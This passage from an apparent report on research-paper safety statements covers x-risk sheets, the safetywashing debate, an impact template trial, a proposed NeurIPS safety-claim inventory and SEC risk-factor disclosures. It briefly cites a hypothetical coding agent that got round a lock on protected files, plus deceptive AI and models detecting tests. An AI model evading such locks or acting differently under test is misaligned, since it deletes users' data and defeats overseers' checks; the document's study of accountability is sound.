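The NIME statements suggest that the choice of questions may matter as much as the duty to answer them. Several researchers have designed forms with questions that a stock phrase can't answer. Nobody seems to have studied any of these forms over several years, so we can't tell from them whether answers decay into boilerplate. They are more useful for seeing which questions get specific answers in the first place.

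### The x-risk sheet

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a danger that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) introduced a questionnaire on how a safety paper bears on such risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika also wanted authors to consider whether their paper advances general capabilities, meaning broad abilities such as reasoning and planning. They call this side effect a capabilities externality. For example, a new training method may make a model both more truthful and more intelligent, and greater intelligence can make a model either safer or more dangerous.

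The sheet has seven questions to answer in prose and eight boxes to tick. Hendrycks and Mazeika completed it for five existing papers. One was their own work on Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with notes on which actions are immoral, so that researchers can measure how well an AI agent behaves. In shortened form, the prose answers were:

| Question | Answer for Jiminy Cricket |
|---|---|
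| 1. How does the work reduce existential risk? | It lets researchers measure immoral behaviour and offers a way to reduce it |
| 2. Which dangers does it affect directly? | Mainly badly specified goals |
| 3. Which contributing factors does it affect indirectly? | Test requirements, standards, safety culture |
| 4. In what future scenario could it prevent a large loss of life? | An AI in charge of safety-critical systems does harm because it doesn't know basic human values |
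| 9. How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | The games overlap with an existing set, so they add little for training more capable agents |
| 10. How might it hasten capabilities or x-risk? | The team made it more efficient to generate text with the language model GPT-2 |
| 15. Anything to clarify? | The speed-up was minor, and other tools already offered a similar one |

The answer to question 10 is the best of these, because few other papers could give it. Hendrycks and Mazeika included the question to press authors to find drawbacks in their own work. The answer to question 4 would fit almost any paper on teaching ethics to machines. Question 3 invites even vaguer replies, and four of the five completed sheets claim a benefit to safety culture.

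Hendrycks and Mazeika had good reason to ask question 3, because modern accident analysis traces failures to many interacting factors, such as poor monitoring or pressure to cut corners. If authors could mention only direct causes, they would have to leave out useful work on those factors. But almost any author who writes about safety can claim to improve safety culture, and no reader could prove otherwise.

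The tick boxes cover weaknesses, such as fragile results, and signs that the work advances capabilities. One box lists general goals that a paper might serve, including efficiency. Hendrycks and Mazeika left it unticked for Jiminy Cricket because the speed-up was so small. That is reasonable, but someone who looked only at the boxes would not have learned about the speed-up.

Elsewhere in the paper, they recommend that safety researchers measure both the safety gain and the effect on general ability, for instance by reporting accuracy on a standard image-recognition test. The sheet doesn't ask for either figure. Asking for them would make it harder to fill with generalities, because other researchers can rerun a test but can only agree or disagree with a sentence about a paper's focus on safety.

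### The dispute over safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting work as helpful to safety when it helps little or not at all. Scholl (2022) proposed the word, by analogy with greenwashing, in the LessWrong post *Safetywashing*. Scholl expected the temptation to grow as the field attracted money and attention. One example was a new company that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

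Hendrycks, commenting as Dan H, proposed x-risk sheets as a remedy. Authors who claimed that a paper reduced existential risk would have to explain how, and give evidence that they weren't just advancing capabilities. He linked to a new paper from his group that included a completed sheet.

X-risk sheets reminded a commenter called Bird Concept of the safety questionnaires that psychology students fill in before running a study. In the commenter's experience, most students did what they had planned anyway and bent their answers to fit just before the deadline, while a few very conscientious ones used the form to show off their "box ticking diligence". Bird Concept also quoted the linked sheet's claim that better machine forecasting could help political leaders cope with a turbulent world. The commenter thought that nearly any AI paper helps with existential risk at that level of abstraction.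 If many authors had to fill in sheets, those with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to claim a benefit.

TW123, who worked for Hendrycks, agreed that people would exploit questionnaires but thought they would exploit conversations and vague blog posts more. Without the sheet, the forecasting team could still tell funders that its work was relevant to safety, and change the explanation for each listener. A sheet commits the team to one written version. It also requires authors to address capabilities directly, and critics can challenge a specific answer instead of whatever the authors choose to mention.

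Bird Concept's comment partly supports TW123, since Bird Concept could quote the forecasting claim only because the authors had written it down. However, the claim was that forecasting "could help", which nobody can refute. Bird Concept had spent two years building a forecasting platform and left because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). That experience is relevant, but it doesn't show that the sheet was wrong. The sheet made the disagreement visible, but neither side could use it to settle the question.

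The two were closer on who should have to answer. TW123 would be "a bit worried" if every conference included the sheets, and preferred to require them only for papers that claim to be about AI safety or seek safety funding. The wording of question 1 supports this, because it asks how the work is "intended to reduce existential risks". The team with the coding agent had no such intention, so it would have to leave the answer blank or invent the kind of benefit Scholl was complaining about.

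Another commenter, MathiasKB, pointed out that people also mislead themselves, which no form can easily fix. MathiasKB had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy with only a weak idea of how this would make AI safer, and found that many colleagues justified their work by indirect benefits such as "field-building". An author in that position could answer question 3 sincerely.

### Where the sheet has appeared

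Nobody appears to have counted the papers with an x-risk sheet. Hendrycks wrote in 2022 that his group now included them, and he and Mazeika co-wrote *Representation Engineering* (2023), which has one. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) and *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), both by researchers elsewhere, also include the sheet. All three teams were writing about safety and chose to use it, so their answers are probably better than those a requirement would produce.

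Each paper gives a real answer to Question 10. *Representation Engineering*, on reading and steering a model's internal workings, warns that people may worry less about deceptive AI and race ahead faster. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* mentions bad actors who might deliberately give AI systems conflicting goals, but adds that much current AI work is already like that. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* says that follow-up work might improve capabilities, but that the paper is unlikely to lead to this. These admissions tend to come with reassurance, as do the limitations in language-technology papers.

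The consistency paper gives its most useful answer to the open question at the end. It states that a model that fails the checks has something wrong with it, but that passing them should never count as a safety guarantee. Anyone planning to use the checks to approve a model can act on this warning.

### A template tested on research interns

Forms may also help people who are willing to think about harm but don't know how. Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed academic computer scientists in 2023 about the unintended consequences of their research. According to the summary in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Vaughan, 2025), these researchers often lacked training and experience, and had few chances to work with experts from other fields. They also had little incentive, because considering consequences could delay publication. A compulsory heading gives researchers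 some incentive to consider harm but doesn't teach them how to do it.

Deng and colleagues tried to supply more of the knowledge. They interviewed 25 researchers with industry experience and worked with them and 16 impact assessment experts to revise a template. The seventh version has 16 questions covering, in order, the project and its intended uses, the people it might affect, its possible benefits and harms, and plans to reduce the harms. Researchers consider harm from intended use, accidental misuse and deliberate abuse. They then judge how likely and how large each harm is, decide which ones matter most, and write down what they can do about them.

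One of the experts had often seen researchers acknowledge a harm and propose nothing. Another accepted that some remedies are a company's or society's job, but wanted researchers to name who was responsible. The template therefore asks what researchers will do to get others to act if they can't act themselves. In the NeurIPS statements, authors commonly just left the problem to practitioners or future research.

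For the trial, 15 interns at a large American technology company, mostly PhD students, each spent up to a week applying the template to a current project. They took about 80 minutes on average, and 11 of them returned to it at least once. The median response was 838 words long, about six times the length of a typical NeurIPS impact statement. Deng and colleagues then asked them to rate statements about the template from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

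| Statement, shortened | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| It helped me identify people my research might affect | 4.40 |
| It could help me draft an impact statement for my paper | 4.40 |
| I would recommend it to other researchers | 4.27 |
| It helped me identify negative effects | 4.07 |
| It helped me prepare ways to reduce them | 3.67 |
| I would use it again | 3.53 |

All 15 would recommend the template to others, but only seven agreed that they would use it again. The main complaints were its length and poor fit with some fields. One intern said they would complete it again if somebody were going to discuss it in a meeting, but perhaps not voluntarily. An intern in reinforcement-learning theory found most of the impact questions irrelevant and wrote 147 words in 25 minutes, which may have been enough for that project.

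The best evidence that the template can change research comes from an intern who was building technology for blind people and had assumed that an assistive tool could do no harm. After completing the template, the intern had found unintended consequences and planned to change the design. The intern could still do so, whereas most authors write a conference statement when it is too late to change theirs.

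The ratings are weak evidence. The participants volunteered, received a $50 gift card and knew that the designers would read their opinions, and the trial had no comparison group. Deng and colleagues also didn't analyse what the interns had written, because the answers would have revealed unpublished projects, so the trial can't show whether the template produces substantive statements or just long ones. They suggest comparing statements written with and without the template. If the template raised the share of substantive statements from 40% to 60%, such a study would need about 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

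One expert said their organisation saw "a drastic improvement" in the quality of assessments when it told researchers that their managers and some senior executives would read them. This remark may matter more than any of the ratings. It is one person's account, but it fits the earlier toy model, in which authors take more care when someone is likely to notice an empty answer.

### An inventory of safety claims

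*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a form that starts from the claims authors have already made. It defines a frontier AI safety claim as a published assertion that a highly capable general-purpose model is below a threshold of concern, adequately safeguarded or suitable for release. The paper argues that such claims influence governments while the evidence for them is often secret, so the most consequential claims are among the hardest to check.

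The rule would cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing, starting at 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. It would also cover smaller models if the paper reports a test for certain dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons or attacking computers without human direction. A benchmark score would not count as a safety claim by itself, but it would if the authors used it to argue that the model was safe enough to release.

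Authors would answer five new questions in the NeurIPS checklist. The first is whether the paper makes a frontier safety claim, and most authors could answer "no" and stop. Authors who answer "yes" would list each claim in an inventory, with the evidence needed to check it, the exact model version, the test conditions and the uncertainty.

Suppose the coding-agent team had built its agent on a frontier model and called it safe to release because it had deleted no protected files in 500 runs. In the inventory, the team would have to state which version it had tested and whether the lock on other folders was switched on. It would also have to report that, even with no deletions in 500 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. The claim would then cover only one version under one set of conditions, and another team could try to refute it.

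Some evidence is too dangerous to publish, so Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure:

| Level | Who sees the evidence | What authors may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Whatever the evidence supports |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified claim |
| Restricted | No outside reviewer | Background only, nothing that justifies a release |

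The restricted level is the cleverest part of the design. Authors can usually be vague without penalty. Here they may keep everything secret, but then they can't conclude that the model is safe enough, which is the claim they wanted to publish.

An invented example in the paper shows what a panel could add. A team confidentially reports that its model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 test prompts. The panel accepts the claim within its stated scope but notes that the automatic judge disagreed with people on about 8% of a sample, and that nobody tested the model as an agent or checked whether it could detect that it was being tested. A reviewer who saw only the summary could not have found the judge's disagreement with people.

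Vishwarupe and colleagues would introduce the checklist questions in the first year, try the panel on at most five papers in the second, and add penalties in the third. Authors who gave a poor justification would have to revise. If they refused to move to a more open level, the paper would carry a "Restricted Claim" label. Requesting confidential review in bad faith would lead to desk rejection.

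The panel would be hard to expand. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that each paper would take 40 to 60 hours. At that rate, reviewing 1% of the submissions to NeurIPS 2025 would have taken roughly 9,000 to 13,000 hours. They propose sharing the work among government AI safety institutes and other evaluators, and letting a single specialist handle less sensitive evidence.

They point out that medical ethics boards already review confidential data, which is a good answer to the objection that dangerous evidence must stay secret. They propose fixed terms, access logs and a ban on judging recent collaborators to address the worry that companies might influence the panel. Their answer is weaker on whether companies need NeurIPS at all. They argue that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, but their own main example is Claude Mythos Preview, whose maker, Anthropic, published its safety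 evidence in its own reports, where a conference rule would not have applied.

### Who answers, who checks, and what could prove an answer wrong

| | X-risk sheet | Impact template | Claim inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Authors who say their paper reduces existential risk | Researchers who choose to, or whose employer requires it | Authors who say a frontier model is safe enough |
| Who checks | Any reader | Colleagues or managers, if anyone | Reviewers, plus a panel for secret evidence |
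| Can an answer be shown false? | Sometimes, for effects on capabilities; hardly ever, for future scenarios | Seldom for predicted harms; later on, for promised safeguards | Often, within the stated test conditions |

The inventory looks the most resistant to boilerplate, mainly because it covers tests that the team has already run. It is also the narrowest, because it only checks claims the team chose to make. The template can lead researchers to a harm they hadn't thought of, as it did for the intern. A safety section needs both approaches. The section could include an open question about what might go wrong, then require the version, conditions and results for any claim that the team has dealt with a problem.

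### Asking fewer authors

Safety sections may stay informative longer under a targeted rule than under a universal one. Authors with nothing to report don't have to write filler, so newcomers find fewer empty examples to copy. Organisers can write questions that suit the work, instead of asking a theorist about users. Reviewers also have more time to read each answer. If a rule had applied to 3% of the submissions to NeurIPS 2025, each ethics reviewer would have had about one section to read, compared with 34 under a universal rule.

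The drawback of a targeted rule is that it misses some risky papers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers carry a particular risk. If a universal rule gets a substantive statement from 40% of them, it produces 40 such statements. If a targeted rule reaches only half of the risky papers but gets a substantive statement from 80% of those, it also produces 40. The targeted rule would save hundreds of other authors some work, but 50 risky papers would contain no statement at all, and their readers might assume there was nothing to worry about.

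A trigger based on what authors claim is especially easy to avoid. It can deter safetywashing, because authors must answer questions about every safety claim they make. But a team that releases a risky agent and never mentions safety has no questions to answer. Under the proposal for NeurIPS, a team with a smaller model could also stay out of scope by not testing for dangerous abilities, although the designers want teams to test. Authors who don't realise that their work raises a risk won't trigger the questions either.

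The trigger for a safety section could be something the team did, such as releasing a model's weights or building a system that acts on a user's computer. Reviewers can check such facts without guessing at the authors' intentions. Every author would answer one short question about the trigger, and only those who answered "yes" would write a section. As suggested earlier for ICML's ready-made sentence, experts could check a random sample of the papers marked "no" to find out whether the trigger was too narrow.

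## Older mandates outside machine learning: company risk factors and data-sharing statements

The longest-running conference rules are only about five years old, but two rules outside machine learning have longer records. Since 2005, public companies in the United States have had to list their risks in their annual reports, which is much like including a safety section about the business. Many scientific journals require authors to state whether others can get their data, and readers can test that statement by requesting the data.

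### Why companies list everything

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, requires companies to discuss "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky" in their annual report on Form 10-K. Before the SEC added this requirement, companies had to discuss these risks only when offering shares or bonds to the public, though some volunteered the information. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) points out that companies don't have to estimate how likely a risk is or what it would cost them.

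Companies also have a legal reason to list many risks, since shareholders may sue over a problem the company never mentioned. American law gives some protection to forecasts that come with "meaningful cautionary language", and Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, argue that the compulsory risk factors may qualify as such language. Adding a risk takes a few sentences and may one day help the company win a lawsuit. In its 2009 filing, which Campbell and colleagues quote, the gun maker Remington Arms warned of economic downturns, "weather and other Acts of God", and risks it did not yet know about.

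Vague warnings do not always protect a company. Investors sued Credit Suisse for concealing its exposure to mortgage-backed securities, and cited a letter in which the SEC had criticised the bank's risk section. The bank settled for $70 million in 2011. In general, though, judges and the SEC's own reviewers are less likely to find longer and vaguer sections inadequate.

In the toy model, a company's potential loss L is enormous, but the company risks it mainly by omitting a danger and much less by being vague. Researchers have nearly the opposite incentives, because nobody is likely to sue the coding-agent team for omitting a danger, but a reviewer may hold an admitted danger against the paper. We should therefore expect companies to mention too many risks and researchers too few.

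### Longer reports, fewer details

Dyer and colleagues analysed 75,991 annual reports filed by 10,452 companies between 1996 and 2013, and found that the median length rose from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. Text in sentences repeated word for word within the same report rose from about 800 words to almost 3,300. Boilerplate, measured by the stock four-word phrases described earlier, tripled, and so did text that companies carried over from the year before.

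After allowing for company size, losses and other characteristics, Dyer and colleagues found that specific details such as names, dates and sums of money fell by about 0.74 per 1,000 words each year. Over 17 years, that is a drop of 12 or 13 per 1,000 words, compared with an average of 52.

Most of this reflects changes in the rules, so it isn't decay in the sense used here. Nearly all the growth was in text on asset valuation, internal controls against errors and fraud, and risk factors, and each of these subjects had a new requirement. Text on risk factors grew by about 2,100 words, with a jump in 2005. Such text hardly appeared in a comparison set of foreign companies' reports, which the SEC's rule did not cover. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure"*, warned against drawing strong conclusions from any one of these findings, because the study under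 discussion takes such a high-level view.

Dyer and colleagues compared the fifth of companies with the most volatile share prices to the fifth with the least volatile. The riskiest companies had already written a good deal about risk before they had to, and added relatively little once it was required. The safest companies added a lot, and their text had more boilerplate and repetition and fewer details. If every machine-learning paper needed a safety section, theorists would probably respond as the safest companies did, which is a further argument for requiring the section from fewer authors.

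Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick*, found a similar levelling. While disclosing risk factors was voluntary, companies more likely to be sued listed more risks, revised the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. These differences shrank after the SEC made the section compulsory. Either the other companies improved their disclosures or the companies more likely to be sued put less effort into theirs.

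The risk text was also vague, though not especially formulaic. It contained about 14 specific items per 1,000 words, compared with 54 in the parts of the report that did not deal with compliance. Sentences with stock phrases made up 29% of its words, the same as for the whole report. That share was 87% for text on internal controls, where companies and auditors closely follow the wording of the rules. A conference that dictated the content of a safety section too exactly could expect similarly formulaic text.

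### A diluted section under an unchanged rule

The data of Hope and colleagues come closer to a test of decay, because they cover only the risk sections from 2006 to 2011, when the requirement stayed the same. The last column, estimated from the other two, shows how the total number of specific items in an average section changed.

| Year | Average length (words) | Specific items per 100 words | Total specific items (2006 = 100) |
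|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 4,193 | 5.57 | 100 |
| 2007 | 4,495 | 5.55 | 107 |
| 2008 | 4,829 | 5.43 | 112 |
| 2009 | 5,447 | 5.52 | 129 |
| 2010 | 5,732 | 5.35 | 131 |
| 2011 | 6,051 | 5.22 | 135 |

The sections grew by 44% and the details by about 35%, so the added text was roughly a fifth less specific than the original. Quality per word declined slowly, but the sections contained more details in 2011 than in 2006, though readers had to get through another 1,900 words to find them. The companies in the sample changed from year to year, and the financial crisis gave many of them new risks to describe, so even this modest decline may not be a result of fatigue.

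Limitations sections at the ACL conferences have stayed at about 140 words, although they don't count towards the page limit. Researchers gain no legal protection by adding a sentence. They also write a new section for each paper, whereas companies revise last year's risk factors and, as Campbell and colleagues note, very rarely remove a risk once they have listed it. A laboratory that reused one safety section from paper to paper could also end up rarely removing risks, particularly if its lawyers read the drafts.

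A page limit would stop the sections from getting longer, and conferences already know how to enforce one. It would do less to prevent vagueness. An account of how the coding agent got round a lock on protected files takes more space than a warning that agents may behave unexpectedly, so under a tight limit some authors would cut the account and keep the warning. Asking for a short list isn't enough either, since the SEC asked companies for the "most significant" factors and received long lists.

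### What investors still learn

The sections contain information despite the boilerplate. Campbell and colleagues studied 9,076 annual reports from 2005 to 2008, counting words from a list of more than 300 terms related to risk. The average risk section was 4,902 words long, or 11% of the report. Companies that were riskier by financial measures wrote more, and they devoted more of the section to the kinds of risk they faced. A company with heavy debts, for example, wrote more about debt.

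The researchers then used each company's previous section and financial characteristics to predict how much it would write. These explained about 80% of the variation in length. When a company wrote more than predicted, its share price tended to fall around the filing date and to fluctuate more over the following year. Length was mostly predictable, but investors seem to have learned something from the extra text. However, word counts can't show whether that text was specific, and the sample extends into the financial crisis, when share prices were unusually volatile anyway.

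Hope and colleagues used 14,865 reports to test whether share prices moved more when companies' risk sections were more specific. They measured how far each price moved, up or down, in the three days around the filing, after removing the movement they would have expected anyway. The average was about 4%, and it was 0.08 percentage points larger when a risk section was one standard deviation more specific. For a $100 share, that is 8 cents on top of $4. The effect is tiny, but it passed a check. When the researchers matched the 2006 risk sections with share prices from 2001 to 2004, before the rule existed, the relationship disappeared. Sums of money and dates mattered most, while the names of people, places and organisations had no statistically significant effect.

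Their evidence on professional analysts is more striking, but it comes from only 627 cases at one bank, Morgan Stanley, whose analysts give an optimistic and a pessimistic price forecast alongside the main one. A wide gap between the two should mean that the main forecast could be far off. This held for companies with the most specific risk sections, but investors could learn little from the gap for companies with the least specific ones.

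Companies that spent money on research and development wrote less specific risk factors, presumably because details help competitors. Hope and colleagues found no detectable market reaction to how specific these companies' risk factors were. Commercial AI laboratories have the same reason to withhold details, so their safety sections may be vaguest where outsiders most need specifics.

A risk-factor section can be both useful and full of filler. Hope and colleagues reprint one from a maker of heavy-truck parts as an example of high specificity. The company disclosed that the soil and groundwater at its plant in Portland, Oregon, were contaminated, and said when it had joined a state clean-up programme and how much it had set aside. In the same section, it warned that political and economic instability "may increase in the future in foreign markets", which any exporter could write. A conference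 that graded whole sections as substantive or empty would miss this mixture, so it would do better to ask whether a section contains at least one statement that a reader can use.

Repetition can even help, because it makes changes stand out. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Why You Should Read Those Boring 10-K Filings* (2018), economists at Harvard Business School and the University of Illinois at Chicago found that changes in the wording of annual reports predicted later changes in the share price, although investors hardly reacted at first. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* finds that companies that updated their risk factors between annual reports had lower returns around the filing date than those that didn't. In *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium*, larger changes in individual risk factors are associated with less uncertainty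 among investors about how risky a company is. Dyer and colleagues suggest that software could link repeated passages so that investors can easily find what is new. A conference could similarly mark the sentences in a safety section that don't appear in the team's earlier papers.

Company risk factors differ from safety sections mainly in who reads them. Investors lose money if they misjudge a risk, so some of them read the risk factors or pay analysts to do it. The people who would suffer from a danger overlooked in a safety section will mostly never see the paper. Safety sections also have no share price attached, so researchers can't use market reactions as a convenient measure of their effect.

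### What the regulator tried

SEC staff read filings and write to companies about the weaknesses they find. Hope and colleagues describe a letter to Eagle Materials, a building-materials producer whose 2009 filing had warned that economic and market conditions could affect the value of its pension assets. The reviewer called this "too broad and generic" and couldn't see why the risk would be unique to the company. The reviewer was applying the swap test, and the company had to reply. Conference reviewers could apply the same test, but they rarely have the time, and authors can usually ignore them.

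In 2010 the SEC also warned all companies against generic risk factors. Specificity fell that year and again in 2011, so the warning did not visibly reverse the trend. Because every company received the warning, we can't tell whether specificity would have fallen further without it.

The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) was a broader attempt to make filings more readable and to discourage repetition. Akin Gump's *SEC Votes to Adopt Rule Amendments to Modernize Disclosures of Business*, a law firm's summary, lists the changes to the risk section:

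- A company whose section exceeds 15 pages must add a summary of no more than two pages.
- Companies must disclose "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones.
- Risks that could apply to any investment go at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors".

Perkins Coie, another law firm, thought some companies might cut generic risks to stay within 15 pages. The incentive looks weak, because the threshold is 7,500 words at 500 words a page, well above the 2011 average, and a company that exceeds it only has to write a summary. The studies described here use filings from before 2020, so they can't show whether the amendments worked. The separate heading is the most promising idea for a safety section. Authors who feel obliged to mention that any technology can be misused could do so there, where readers could skip it.

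An earlier change did shorten part of the report. From late 2007, auditors could combine their separate reports on a company's accounts and its internal controls. Dyer and colleagues found that the median length of the text on internal controls fell from about 3,900 words in 2006 to about 2,100. Conferences that ask about harm in a checklist, an impact statement and an ethics section could likewise cut some repetition by asking once.

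The SEC also exempts smaller companies from giving risk factors in their annual reports. In May 2026 it proposed further size-based relief, which critics said would let more than 80% of public companies disclose less. Size is a convenient criterion but a poor guide to risk, because small companies are often riskier. A safety rule that exempted small laboratories would have the same weakness.

### Promises of data on request

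In a scientific article's data-availability statement, researchers say where their data are or how to get them. Many write that the data are available "on reasonable request". This sentence would fit almost any article, but unlike most boilerplate it contains a promise to share the data.

In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022), Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak tested whether authors kept their promises to share data. They examined 3,556 articles from January 2019 in the journals of BioMed Central, an open-access publisher. Almost all of the articles, 3,416 (96%), complied with the rule by including a data-availability statement, and in 1,792 the authors said they would share their data. When the researchers asked for the data, 254 of those 1,792 authors (14%) replied and only 122 (6.8%) supplied it.

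Some authors may never have seen the request, because they had changed jobs or a spam filter had caught it. But even if half of those who didn't reply never saw it, only about 12% of the remaining authors supplied their data. Others may have thought the request unreasonable, in which case the usual wording allows them to refuse. Some may have lacked permission from the people they had studied, but then they should not have offered to share the data.

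Researchers in some fields are more likely to keep a promise to share data. Vines, Andrew and colleagues asked population geneticists for their data and obtained more than half of the datasets (*Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data*, 2013).

A forecast of harm is much harder to test than a promise. If the coding-agent team warns that its system could help a novice write malware, and nobody reports a case within two years, the warning may still have been right, because the danger may have been real but unrealised, or nobody may have traced the malware to the agent. A promise to supply data concerns something the authors can do now, so emailing them is enough to find out whether they will. Safety sections contain promises too, such as the voice-cloning team's promise to withhold its weights, and organisers could easily check a random sample of them.

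### Deposit instead of a promise

Journals can also require authors to deposit their data before publication. Vines and colleagues compared journals with different policies, using papers that relied on the same genetic analysis. Where journals only recommended deposit, readers were hardly more likely to find the data online than where there was no policy. Where journals required both deposit and a statement saying where the data were, the odds of finding the data online were almost a thousand times higher than with no policy. For example, a rise in probability from 1% to 91% would increase the odds by about that much.

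The psychology journal *Cognition* made open data mandatory in 2015. Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues (2018), in *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, compared articles from before and after the change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Articles examined | 417 | 174 |
| Authors said data were available | 104 (25%) | 136 (78%) |
| Data were actually reusable | 23 (6%) | 85 (49%) |

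Besides increasing the number of statements, the requirement raised the share of articles with reusable data almost ninefold. More than a third of the datasets declared available were still incomplete, inaccessible or hard to understand. The researchers also tried to reproduce the main results of 35 articles with reusable data. They fully succeeded for 22, but needed the authors' help for 11 of those.

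A conference could refuse to publish a paper until its authors deposit the test scripts and logs suggested earlier, though it can't make them deposit a forecast. Someone would have to open a sample of the files, because an author in a hurry can upload an unreadable log as easily as paste in a stock sentence.
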